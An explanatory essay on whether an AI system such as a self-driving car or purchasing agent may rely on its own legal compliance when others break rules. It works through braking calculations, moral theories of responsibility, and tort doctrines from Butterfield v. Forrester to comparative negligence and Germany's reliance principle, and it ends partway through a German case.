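# Whether an AI may rely on legal compliance when other parties break the rules

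## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system can be in legal compliance, meaning that it follows every rule that applies to it, and still meet people who break theirs. A self-driving car with a green light may meet a pedestrian crossing on red, and a purchasing agent (software that places orders for a company) may deal with a supplier in breach of contract. When breaking a rule puts the rule-breaker in danger, engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the system's compliance shifts responsibility for an injury onto that person, and about whether the system may let them come to serious harm that it could prevent without giving up much. Most of the detailed work is about self-driving cars, because their designers have to decide in advance how the car will respond and because courts have been ruling on cases about human drivers in the same position for more than a century.

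### A pedestrian at 40 metres

Suppose a self-driving car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, along a dry street where it has right of way. A pedestrian steps out against the signal 40 m ahead. The car needs one second to detect the person and apply the brakes. Its stopping distance is then

*d = vt + v²/2a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The delay uses up 13.9 m. Hard braking at 7 m/s², about seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity, takes another 13.8 m, so the car stops after about 28 m with 12 m to spare. Braking at 3 m/s², a rate passengers find comfortable, takes 32 m, which makes 46 m in all. The car then hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h.

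Any deceleration above about 3.7 m/s² saves the pedestrian, and stopping in time doesn't require superhuman reactions. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) give a reaction time of 1.6 seconds and an average deceleration of 5.4 m/s² for drivers who meet an unexpected obstacle in good visibility and on a road with good grip. At this speed, an average driver would therefore stop in about 40 m, roughly where the pedestrian is.

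With nobody behind the car, prevention requires only a hard stop on a clear road. That makes it easy prevention, meaning an action that averts serious harm while placing only a trivial burden on the agent and its user and no risk on anyone else.

*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), a proposal by Ford staff and the Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, describes motion planners, the programs that choose a car's path and speed. They can treat some requirements, such as avoiding a collision, as hard limits, and others, such as a smooth ride, as goals to meet as far as possible. A designer therefore has to specify whether a pedestrian's crossing against the signal changes how rough a stop the passengers should put up with.

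The gently braking car also may not have kept the rules. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model on which American states base their traffic laws, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians, regardless of its other provisions. Under such a clause, a car can follow the rules on lanes, speed and right of way and still break the code by braking too softly. The question is then what due care requires. A contract or software permission may have no such clause, in which case an agent can comply fully while ignoring the danger.

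### Cheap prevention and the cases around it

Small changes to the street turn this case into different ones, and discussions of self-driving cars often run them together.

If the pedestrian is 25 m away, even the hardest braking leaves the car moving at 22 km/h on impact, the same speed that gentle braking produced from 40 m. The injury would be the same, but at 25 m the brakes cannot prevent it. If the opposite lane is empty, the car might still steer around the person by crossing a double yellow line, but the agent would then have to break a rule itself. The law allows more of this than the text of a traffic code suggests. D'Amato and colleagues cite *Leming v. Texas* (2016), in which the state's highest criminal court said that a driver who prudently leaves the lane to avoid a stray cyclist commits no offence.

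If a car is oncoming, steering across the line would move the risk to a third party who neither created the danger nor controls the agent. Hard braking can do this too. The National Academies guidelines advise road designers not to rely on rapid braking, partly because a following vehicle may run into the back of the one that stops. With a lorry close behind, the 7 m/s² stop from 40 m carries that risk. Braking at 4 m/s² would still stop the car in 38 m and would give the lorry more room, so the agent can usually choose something between full braking and none.

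In the final case, every way out is blocked, and the car will hit somebody whatever it does. This resembles the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. D'Amato and colleagues observe that such dilemmas are uncommon on real roads but have drawn a great deal of attention from researchers and the press. Answers to them don't apply well to the pedestrian at 40 m, because they assume that someone must be harmed, and at 40 m nobody has to be. Stopping at 40 m doesn't even count as what D'Amato and colleagues call exceptional driving, a term they reserve for conflicts between care and the traffic code or between the care due to different people.

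### Senses of responsibility

A party is causally responsible for an injury if its conduct helped cause the injury. When the car brakes gently and hits the pedestrian, both are causally responsible, because the injury would not have happened if the pedestrian had waited or if the car had braked harder. The pedestrian's causal responsibility does not reduce the car's, because there is no fixed amount to divide between them.

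Moral responsibility requires more than causing a danger by breaking a rule. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen sets out conditions for being at least minimally responsible for a dangerous situation. The person acted voluntarily, was in a position to know that the act created a risk too large to neglect, and could have done something else without unreasonable burden. A pedestrian who crosses on red to catch a bus meets all three conditions. A pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker does not, because staying put would have been too dangerous. Kauppinen also imagines marathon runners who follow misleading signs onto an open road that they have every reason to believe is closed to traffic. They cause the danger but could not have known about it. The car's sensors might register much the same thing in all three cases, a person in the road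 where the rules forbid one. "Rule-breaker" therefore has to be a neutral term for anyone whose breach helps create the danger, whether or not they are to blame.

Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong without an adequate excuse, and a person can be responsible without deserving it. Kauppinen argues that a careful motorist whose well-kept car suffers a freak failure bears some responsibility for the danger, because they chose to drive knowing the risk. No one would criticise the motorist for it. The passenger in the braking case is an even clearer example. The car covers 40 m in under three seconds at 50 km/h, so someone reading in the back seat has no realistic chance to step in. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) that blaming such a person for inattention is a form of defamation, because it accuses them of failing in a duty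 they could never have carried out.

Legal liability, meaning that the law can make someone pay compensation or suffer a penalty, need not depend on blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin favour a scheme in which all users of self-driving cars share the cost of the crashes those cars cause, through a tax or compulsory insurance. The passenger would then help pay for the pedestrian's injuries without any implication that they had done wrong. Courts can also divide the cost of an injury between a careless victim and a careless defendant under negligence law.

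"Liability" has a different meaning in moral philosophy than in law. A person is liable to harm in the moral sense if, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to suffer it. Kauppinen stresses that this does not mean they deserve the harm. One can think that the pedestrian who jaywalks for the bus has given up some protection, and also that being hit by a car would be far out of proportion to jaywalking.

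A further question is whose responsibility the system's compliance is supposed to remove. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes a traditional view that driverless cars are not moral agents, which leaves the people who design, sell, own and use them as the ones who could be responsible. Some philosophers disagree, including Christian List, whose work Woollard discusses. List thinks engineers could build a car that makes moral judgements and is responsible for what it does. Even if he is right, the person who set the braking limit at 3 m/s² made a choice about pedestrians well before this one stepped off the kerb.

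### Doing harm and allowing it

Moral philosophers also distinguish doing harm from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* traces one influential account of the distinction to Philippa Foot. On this account, a person does harm by starting the sequence of events that injures the victim, or by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by failing to stop a sequence already under way, or by removing something that would have stopped it. Philosophers still dispute the exact boundary.

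Woollard illustrates the distinction with Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he gets to hospital soon. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below. In another, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could save him by driving into its path, but would then reach hospital too late. In both versions, Victor faces the same harm and Bob would die if he spared him. Yet it seems that Bob may drive past the rolling boulder but may not push the one blocking the road, because doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

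The comparison with ordinary driving suggests that braking too gently can be a way of doing harm, rather than merely failing to help. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too frightened to swerve, Woollard argues, the driver does harm despite having done nothing, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. By contrast, Woollard says that someone who watches a log roll downhill towards an enemy and declines to put a stone in its way may act very badly, but only allows the harm. The driver of a moving car cannot claim to be an onlooker, because the car is what strikes the victim.

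No one's relationship to a self-driving car is quite the same as a driver's to an ordinary car, and Woollard doubts that existing concepts settle who, if anyone, counts as doing what the car does. Society may need to adopt a convention. Woollard still rejects the idea that no constraint applies. If a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road and an innocent pedestrian is trapped in front of it, the car should stop, even though the delay will kill the passenger. A passenger's comfort is a weaker reason, so it cannot justify driving on either. Because the pedestrian has broken no rule, the case shows how strong the protection is before any breach, but not how much of it a breach removes.

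Software agents are often further from the harm. A purchasing agent might learn from a supplier's email that the supplier is storing solvent next to a heater in its own warehouse, against its contract and the safety rules. The agent could fix the problem with one message to the site manager. It did not create the danger and controls nothing that will hurt anyone, so its position is more like that of the person watching the log. Its reasons to act may be weaker than a car's reasons to brake, but there is very little to weigh against them. On Woollard's account, people may sometimes stand by because their bodies and belongings would otherwise be at everyone else's disposal. A machine's body does not belong to it in that way. Its owner has a property claim over it, but that claim counts for much less than a person's claim over their own body.

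Some agents will fall between the car and the onlooker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who put poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Intuitively, she must give the warning even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning, which is more than we ask of an ordinary bystander. An agent that has sent out a delivery lorry and then learns that people are standing in a loading bay closed to pedestrians resembles her in that its own earlier act is about to do the damage. Unlike her, it did nothing wrong when it acted.

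### Four views

The first view is that compliance is enough. A system that has kept its rules has done all it had to do, and anyone who breaks the rules is responsible for the injuries that result. The second view is that care is still owed after another party's breach. The duty of care is the legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure people whom one's conduct could foreseeably harm. Gerdes, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), says a car owes this duty even to someone who drives through a red light, within the car's physical limits and without involving anyone else in the conflict. Kauppinen defends a third view, that whoever created the danger should bear it. When a risk has to fall on someone, it should by default fall on a person morally responsible for the situation. The fourth view counts harm regardless of fault, so an injury to a pedestrian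 who crossed on red weighs as much as the same injury to one who waited for green, both in designing the car and in judging its safety from real crashes.

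## How tort law treats a victim who was also at fault

Tort law is the branch of civil law under which injured people claim compensation from those who wronged them. Most road injury claims are for negligence, and the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove four things: that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is a kind of damage the law compensates. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between the two is close enough, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause.

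Suppose a self-driving car brakes at 3 m/s² and hits a pedestrian who stepped out against the signal 40 m ahead, breaking the pedestrian's leg. The car's operator owes a duty of care to people on the road. A jury could well find a breach, because the car could safely have braked hard enough to stop in time. The gentle braking helped cause the broken leg, which counts as damage. The red light affects what a reasonable driver would have expected, but it does not remove any of the four elements of negligence.

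The pedestrian's own carelessness is the basis of a separate defence called contributory negligence. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines it as conduct by the plaintiff that falls below the standard people should meet to protect themselves and that contributes to the plaintiff's harm. Claims over self-driving cars may also rest on product liability, which has its own rules, but courts worked out how a victim's fault affects a claim mainly in negligence cases, starting with one about a man riding a horse.

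### The complete bar

In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), Forrester was repairing his house in Derby and had put a pole across part of the road beside it, leaving a free way round by another street. Butterfield left a public house at about eight on an August evening, when it was still light enough to see the pole from a hundred yards away. He was riding as fast as his horse could go, hit the pole and was badly hurt. The trial judge told the jury to find for Forrester if a rider taking ordinary care could have avoided the pole, and they did. The King's Bench refused a new trial. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, said that the claim could succeed only if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and the plaintiff had taken ordinary care.

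Later courts turned this into a complete bar, under which any contributing carelessness by the plaintiff, however slight, defeats the claim. Forrester had broken the rules, but Ellenborough held that Forrester's fault did not excuse Butterfield from looking out for himself, so Butterfield recovered nothing. The case therefore gives little support to a road user who ignores a danger because someone else wrongly created it. Ellenborough also remarked that people may not deliberately ride into someone who is on the wrong side of the road.

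Courts offered several justifications for the bar. The American torts scholar William Prosser reviewed them in a 1953 article, which the Supreme Court of California quoted at length in a footnote to *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). The most common was that the plaintiff's negligence came between the defendant's negligence and the injury, so the defendant's negligence was no longer the proximate cause. Prosser replied that if two careless drivers collide and injure a bystander, neither driver's negligence relieves the other of liability, and he saw no reason for a different answer when one driver sues the other. The same reasoning counts against the idea that a pedestrian's breach relieves the car of all responsibility.

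Prosser also rejected the theory that the bar punishes careless plaintiffs, since courts let some plainly careless plaintiffs win. He doubted that the prospect of losing a future lawsuit deters a speeding motorist, and pointed out that the bar might equally encourage defendants to be careless. He thought the bar arose because early nineteenth-century judges were strongly individualistic and it helped them stop juries from imposing heavy liability on growing industries. If he was right, the bar is poor evidence of what people thought a careful party owed to a careless one.

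### The last opportunity

In *Davies v. Mann*, decided by the Court of Exchequer in 1842, the owner of a donkey had tied its forefeet together and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. The defendant's wagon, drawn by three horses, came down a slight slope at what a witness called a "smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses. The wagon ran over the donkey, which died soon afterwards, and the jury awarded the owner forty shillings.

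The defendant's barrister asked for a new trial, arguing that turning the donkey loose was illegal, that this act was the main cause of the injury, and that the injury would not have happened without it. This is close to the argument that a rule-breaker's breach shifts responsibility away from everyone else. The judges had to assume that the donkey was lawfully on the road, because the defendant had not denied it in his pleadings, but they said the outcome would have been the same if it had been there illegally. The driver could have avoided the donkey with proper care and did not. Otherwise, the court said, a man could justify driving over goods left on the highway, or over someone asleep there, or deliberately running into a carriage that was on the wrong side of the road.

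Lawyers came to call this doctrine last clear chance. It lets a careless plaintiff recover from a defendant who had the final opportunity to avoid the harm and negligently missed it. The Exchequer quoted *Butterfield* with approval and did not think it was departing from that case. It read *Butterfield* to mean that a careless plaintiff loses only if ordinary care would have let them escape the consequences of the defendant's negligence. Butterfield could have steered round the stationary pole, but the donkey could not get out of the wagon's way.

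### Helpless and inattentive victims

Pedestrians are seldom helpless, so American courts had to decide how to treat those who could have saved themselves by looking up. By 1965, the Restatement (Second) of Torts had separate rules for helpless and inattentive victims.

Section 479 deals with the helpless plaintiff, who can no longer avoid the harm even by being careful, such as a jaywalker who has fallen in the road and cannot get up. The plaintiff can recover if the defendant knew of their situation, had reason to realise the danger, and negligently failed to use an existing opportunity to avoid the harm. The same applies if the defendant did not know of the situation but would have known by keeping the lookout they owed the plaintiff.

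Section 480 deals with the inattentive plaintiff, who could still escape the danger by paying attention. Someone crossing the road while reading a phone can recover only if the defendant actually knew they were there and had reason to realise that they were not paying attention. It isn't enough that the defendant should have seen them. A pedestrian who sees the car coming and could easily step back but keeps walking fits neither section, so the complete bar still defeats the claim.

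The California Court of Appeal applied the rule for inattentive victims in *Overacker v. Key System*. Edwin Overacker looked left from the kerb in Alameda, saw a bus about 215 feet (66 m) away and stepped into an unmarked crosswalk. He took about six steps without looking at the bus again, and it hit him. The driver testified that he had seen Overacker when the bus was 100 to 125 feet (30 to 38 m) from the crosswalk. The court held that the jury could find Overacker negligent and still find that the driver should have realised Overacker was unaware of the bus and acted to avoid him. It did not matter that Overacker's inattention lasted until impact, which the court observed is true of every pedestrian who carelessly fails to notice a danger.

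Oddly, this distinction means that a driver who sees an inattentive pedestrian and reacts badly may owe full compensation, while one who never saw the same pedestrian because they were looking at the radio may owe nothing. For a self-driving car, the result could depend on whether the software had detected the pedestrian and predicted that they would keep walking. Courts would have to decide whether a detection in the car's logs counts as knowledge. If it does, section 480 would apply to more cases as sensors improve.

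North Carolina's courts also do not apply last clear chance where a reasonably prudent person in the defendant's position could not have acted effectively. With the pedestrian 40 m away, the car has a chance to act effectively. At 25 m, even the hardest braking ends in a collision, so the plaintiff would have to identify some other action that would have worked.

### Dividing the loss

The last clear chance doctrine softened the bar on recovery by careless plaintiffs, but it moved the whole loss to the careless defendant rather than dividing it. In Britain, the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 replaced the bar with a rule that lets courts divide the loss. The court reduces the damages by an amount it considers fair, given the claimant's share of responsibility for the damage.

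A victim can lose part of their compensation without having caused the accident. In *Froom v Butcher*, a 1970s case about a person who was not wearing a seat belt, Lord Denning reduced the damages by 20 per cent. He said the question was what caused the damage, not what caused the accident.

California made the change thirty years after Britain. Nga Li was driving north in Los Angeles when she turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic to reach a service station. A Yellow Cab came over a hill, went through a yellow light at about 30 mph, and struck the back of her car. The trial court found that the cab's speed was unsafe and that Li had turned when the approaching cab was an immediate hazard. Both drivers were negligent, so under the old rule Li got nothing. The Supreme Court of California reversed the judgment. It reasoned that if liability depends on fault, the extent of liability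 should depend on the extent of fault. It added that juries were already quietly reducing awards instead of denying them, in a haphazard way that damaged confidence in the courts.

The court then had to choose a form of comparative negligence, the rule that reduces compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. Under the pure form, a plaintiff who was 90 per cent at fault still recovers 10 per cent of the loss. Under the modified form, the plaintiff recovers nothing once their share reaches a threshold, usually 50 or 51 per cent. The main argument for a threshold was that it is wrong for someone more at fault to collect from someone less at fault. The court chose the pure form because it thought a threshold only moved the arbitrary cutoff to a different point. Under a 50 per cent threshold, a plaintiff with 49 per cent of the fault recovers 51 per cent of the loss, while one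 with 50 per cent recovers nothing.

The court also abolished last clear chance. Under the old bar, a careless plaintiff had needed that doctrine to recover anything. Once courts could divide the loss, keeping it would have given some careless plaintiffs full compensation, which the court called a windfall. A driver's easy final chance to stop is now a reason to assign the driver a larger share of the fault. However, some states kept the doctrine for a time after adopting comparative negligence, and the District of Columbia still keeps it alongside a comparative rule for pedestrians.

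Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia retain the complete bar for ordinary negligence claims. The District of Columbia does too, with an exception for people outside cars. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists ten states with the pure form, ten with a 50 per cent threshold and twenty-five with a 51 per cent threshold. Under South Dakota's own rule, a negligent plaintiff can recover only if the negligence was slight.

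The District's exception dates from 2016. Under the D.C. Council's *Contributory negligence limitation*, a pedestrian or cyclist hit by a car loses the claim only if their negligence was greater than that of all the defendants together. Maryland legislators proposed a similar rule in 2026. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce defended the existing bar in its testimony, *House Bill 466* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the bill as dead after a committee sent it for further study in March.

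Some US states have recently made recovery harder for plaintiffs who were mostly at fault. Florida gave up pure comparative fault in 2023. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) replaced that state's pure rule with a 51 per cent threshold from January 2026. New York otherwise keeps the pure rule, but in May 2026 it began to deny compensation in most car-injury cases to plaintiffs more at fault than the defendants. The New York State Bar Association's *New York State Law Digest* (2026) describes this change as part of a package apparently aimed at lowering insurance premiums.

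### One claim under each rule

Suppose the pedestrian's injuries cost $100,000, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the pedestrian and 40 per cent on the operator of the car. If *L* is the loss and *f* the victim's share of the fault, the pure form awards

*L*(1 − *f*) = $100,000 × 0.4 = $40,000

The modified form uses the same formula below its threshold and awards nothing above it. The table also shows what happens if the jury divides the fault differently.

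| Rule | Victim 60% at fault | Victim 50% at fault | Victim 40% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Complete bar, but last clear chance applies | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Modified, 50% threshold | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Modified, 51% threshold | $0 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

A British court that found the pedestrian 60 per cent at fault would award 40 per cent of the loss. In the District of Columbia, the same pedestrian would recover nothing unless the last clear chance doctrine applied, in which case they would recover the full loss. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, a plaintiff over Michigan's fault threshold still recovers a reduced sum for economic losses such as medical bills, but nothing for non-economic losses such as pain.

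Because of the thresholds, the jury's view of the last few seconds before a crash can greatly change the award. Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a jury in a state with a 51 per cent threshold first assigns the pedestrian 60 per cent of the fault, then learns that slightly harder braking would have avoided the crash. If it then lowers the pedestrian's share to 45 per cent, the award rises from nothing to $55,000. Under pure comparative fault, the same change would add only $15,000.

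### What a driver owes a pedestrian outside a crosswalk

A driver has a duty to take care even when they would owe no compensation. Section 11-504 of the model Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to take due care around every pedestrian, to give a warning when necessary, and to take proper precaution on seeing a child or someone who is obviously confused, incapacitated or intoxicated. Drivers therefore owe due care even to people who are breaking the rules, and more than that to people who may not be able to protect themselves.

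States that keep the complete bar have adopted this duty too. Alabama Code's *Drivers to exercise care* (2006) follows the model almost word for word, and Maryland Statutes' *Drivers to Exercise Due Care* (2023) imposes the same basic obligation. In both states, a driver can therefore break the law by failing to brake for a jaywalker, even when the bar denies the jaywalker compensation.

North Carolina's model jury instruction *Motorist's Duty Toward Pedestrian* (N.C.P.I., 2020) allows a driver to assume that a pedestrian will obey the law and give way, until something puts the driver on notice otherwise. The driver must yield to a pedestrian who is oblivious to the danger only when the driver sees, or with reasonable care should see, that the pedestrian is unaware of it and will therefore keep moving into it.

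This assumption allows traffic to flow. If drivers had to stop for everyone standing on a kerb, a green light would be of little use. A self-driving car may therefore pass a person waiting at a red signal without acting as if they were about to step out. Once that person walks into the road looking the other way, the assumption no longer holds, and the car has to respond to what they are doing. The words "should see" also prevent an operator from relying on the assumption just because the software missed evidence that a reasonably careful driver would have noticed.

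The instruction is less clear about a pedestrian who knows the car is coming and steps out anyway, because it bases the duty to yield on the pedestrian being unaware of the car. But it also repeats the general statutory duty and requires the care of a reasonably prudent person in the circumstances, so no sensible reading permits a driver to hit a pedestrian just because the pedestrian knew the car was coming.

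### Why breaking a statute counts for more than obeying one

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute, such as a traffic law, can also establish by itself that a person was negligent. Section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) requires that the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that happened and that the victim belongs to the class of people it was designed to protect. If a driver runs a red light and hits someone in the crosswalk, the jury doesn't have to decide whether a reasonable driver would have stopped. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, part of an open torts casebook, explains that the court borrows the standard of care already set by the legislature.

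The doctrine can also count against a plaintiff. A pedestrian who crosses on red breaks a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, so the breach may establish contributory negligence. But Section 15 of the same Restatement excuses violations that are reasonable in light of a person's childhood or physical disability, and violations by a person who neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the statute apply. In Kauppinen's example, misleading signs sent marathon runners onto an open road, so the runners would have a good case for the second excuse.

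Courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence that a defendant was careful, but a jury can still find that the circumstances outweigh it. A legislature that sets a 50 km/h limit has decided that driving faster is unreasonable, but driving at 50 km/h can still be unreasonable in thick fog or when a child chases a ball into the road. The legislature could not write a separate rule for every such case, so it leaves them to the general duty of care.

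Geistfeld (2023) argues that one principle explains how courts treat both breach of a statute or regulation and compliance with it. When the rule rests on a policy decision that is relevant to a negligence claim, courts give effect to that decision. A breach matters because lawmakers have already decided that the conduct was not careful enough. Compliance settles the question only if they also decided that no further precaution was necessary. Suppose a regulator set a maximum braking rate for self-driving cars after weighing the danger to pedestrians against the danger of rear-end collisions. An operator that followed the rule would have a strong argument that it was not negligent, but one that chose a limit of 3 m/s² for its passengers' comfort would not, because no regulator had made that choice.

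Compliance with a contract is an even weaker defence. Two companies can agree on what they owe each other, but they generally cannot reduce the care that either owes to a stranger. For example, if a delivery firm's contract makes the customer responsible for keeping people out of the loading bay, the firm's driver must still look before reversing.

Sometimes care would require breaking a rule, as when a car can avoid a pedestrian only by crossing a double yellow line. The law may excuse that breach, including through the defence of necessity. Braking harder on a clear road needs no such excuse, so an operator can hardly cite the traffic code as its reason for not braking harder.

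### When there is no duty to help

These rules apply only if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Common-law systems, such as those of England and most American states, impose no general duty to rescue strangers. A passer-by who sees a man lying drunk in the road can usually walk on without being liable for what happens to him, even if moving him would be easy and safe. The last clear chance doctrine does not change this, even if the passer-by had the final opportunity to prevent the harm. It applies only to a defendant who was negligent in missing that opportunity, and a person cannot be negligent in law without a duty of care.

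The driver coming down the same road owes the man a duty of care, which includes braking. In *Davies v. Mann*, someone else had tied up the donkey, but the wagon driver was in charge of the wagon that ran over it.

The law also makes exceptions for people who are not in the middle of a dangerous activity. Someone whose earlier conduct created the danger must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, and in modern American law this duty can apply even if the conduct was blameless. For example, a motorist whose load falls onto the road through no fault of their own cannot simply drive away. Other duties come from relationships, such as those between carriers and passengers or employers and employees, and from starting a rescue on which the victim depends.

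These distinctions matter more for software agents than for cars. If a company's agent has sent out a lorry and the company then learns that people are standing in a closed loading bay, it has helped create the danger and probably has to warn someone. The purchasing agent that reads about solvent next to a heater in a supplier's warehouse did not help create that danger. The company using it may have no common-law duty to act unless it has a special relationship with the people there or has taken on responsibility for their safety. The supplier's breach is irrelevant to this result, which would be the same if every worker in the warehouse had followed every rule, because the company had no part in creating the danger.

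### What payment rules can show about morality

The Supreme Court of California warned in a footnote to *Li* against treating a jury's percentages as measurements of moral responsibility, explaining that "fault" means only negligence in the legal sense. If a jury assigns a pedestrian 60 per cent of the fault, the jury thinks the pedestrian fell further short of reasonable care than the driver did. That does not mean that the pedestrian deserved to be hit or that the driver was allowed to take less care.

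The awards themselves are also an unreliable guide, because the same conduct produces anything from nothing to $100,000 depending on the state. Legislatures choose among these rules partly for reasons that have little to do with what one road user owes another. New York's recent change was apparently about insurance premiums. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) on that state's bill concentrated on what larger payouts would cost public bodies, as such notes are meant to. These concerns are legitimate, but they come up only after somebody has been hurt, so a designer cannot use them to decide whether to let the injury happen.

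Duties of care are better evidence than compensation rules because they apply before the injury and vary much less. Alabama refuses compensation to a careless pedestrian whom California would partly compensate, yet drivers in both states must take care not to hit that pedestrian. Some countries go further and make motorists pay for many such injuries without proof of fault. The judges in *Davies v. Mann* also gave a reason that does not depend on who pays. If the victim's breach were a complete defense, they said, a driver could run over a man asleep in the road. Most people would reject that conclusion even if they blamed the man for sleeping there.

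This evidence is also limited because judges developed the duty of care for conduct that courts can examine and enforce. The absence of a duty to rescue shows how much less the law can require than ordinary morality does. Someone who lets a stranger drown in shallow water to keep their shoes dry may owe no damages, but few people would say that person did nothing wrong. A company that could prevent a warehouse fire with one message may have no legal duty to send it, and its lawyers would be right to say so if asked only about liability.

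## The view that keeping the rules is enough

People who think legal compliance is enough see the traffic code as dividing the work of avoiding collisions among road users. Where the code includes a general duty of care, each user's share already includes braking for a pedestrian who crosses on red, and few people would object. The disputed claim is that a road user who follows the specific rules on signals, speed and right of way may leave the consequences of another person's breach to that person.

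### The case for relying on rules

Traffic works because strangers can predict one another. If a car had to be able to stop for anyone who might step off the kerb 5 m ahead, it could go no faster than about 14 km/h, assuming a one-second delay and hard braking at 7 m/s². Drivers pass crowded pavements at 50 km/h because they expect pedestrians to stay put, and pedestrians cross on green because they expect drivers to stop.

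A traffic code also has an authority that a car company lacks. Legislators answer to voters for how they trade speed against safety, and they publish the rules, so a pedestrian can find out in advance what a red signal requires. A company does not answer to voters for the braking limit in its software, and pedestrians cannot look that limit up. If every manufacturer decided for itself which violations to allow for, pedestrians would face a different unwritten code for each make of car.

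Fixed rules also spare engineers from ranking people by blame. A car can work out who has priority from just the colour of the light and the positions of the people and vehicles. If it adjusted its care to how blameworthy a pedestrian seemed, it would need a theory of blame and would have to apply it within a fraction of a second.

Precise rules are easier to check than safety in general. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua make this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), written for Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, and expect the public to want machines that are a thousand times safer. Engineers would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, to demonstrate that on the road, and would have to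 start again whenever they changed the planning software. If they can state a rule exactly, they can instead try to prove that the software follows it.

Some developers have concluded that both pedestrians and cars should adapt. In 2018 Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, said that the industry should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate, rather than build software that can handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. This is reasonable advice to the public, since a pedestrian can usually avoid the danger by waiting, but a designer still has to decide what the car should do about people who ignore it.

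A more ambitious argument is that ethics adds little to traffic law. The law is meant to keep traffic safe and moving, and any ethics of driving has to start from the same two values, so the legal and ethical demands on a self-driving car are almost the same. Where they seem to conflict, the law usually has a general clause that allows for the ethical reason. In the Netherlands, for example, a driver may go safely through a red light if necessary to get a wounded person to hospital in time. On this argument, designers should spend less effort on moral dilemmas and more on the careful, anticipatory driving that keeps cars out of them.

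Dutch law supports the argument, but it does so by holding drivers to a high standard. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, and it overrides more specific traffic rules. Under Article 185, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuries to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure, which Dutch courts seldom accept. A mistake by a victim over 14 counts as force majeure only if it was so improbable that the driver could not reasonably be expected to allow for it, and the courts do not consider suddenly crossing the road improbable. A younger child's mistake counts only if the child was reckless almost to the point of intent.

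Legal and ethical demands are therefore similar in the Netherlands largely because the law already requires drivers to expect others to break the rules. The same argument cannot show that compliance is enough where the law requires less, as it does of a company that merely learns of a danger in its supplier's warehouse.

### What a driver may assume about other people

German courts have turned the argument about mutual expectations into a doctrine, the *Vertrauensgrundsatz* or reliance principle. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), the country's highest civil court, states in *Schadensersatz nach unfallbedingter Kollision eines Fahrzeugs mit Fußgänger* (2023) that a road user who obeys the rules may expect others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless the visible situation gives reason to think otherwise.

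The case concerned a man who ran across the road on a Berlin bridge at about eleven one night in June 2014. The road was about 12.5 m wide, with one lane in each direction. The man came from the driver's left, probably running at 12 to 18 km/h according to an expert, and crossed the centre line without stopping. The car hit him in its own lane. The Berlin appeal court held that the driver did not have to react until the man crossed the centre line, because a driver may assume that a pedestrian will wait there for an approaching car. By then, the driver could no longer have avoided him.

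The BGH set the decision aside and sent the case back for a new one. It said that drivers must watch the whole width of the road. Unless something gives them cause for doubt, they need not expect an adult to step out just in front of them, or a pedestrian who has stopped in the middle to set off again. But here the man was running without a pause and had given no sign of seeing the car. The appeal court had not decided whether another vehicle blocked the driver's view, so the BGH assumed that the driver could have seen the man from his first step into the road. The man was claiming only half his losses because he accepted half the responsibility.

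The two courts' approaches differ greatly in practice. If the centre line ran down the middle of the road, a man running at 12 to 18 km/h would have taken 1.3 to 1.9 seconds to reach it. A car at 50 km/h covers 17 to 26 m in that time.

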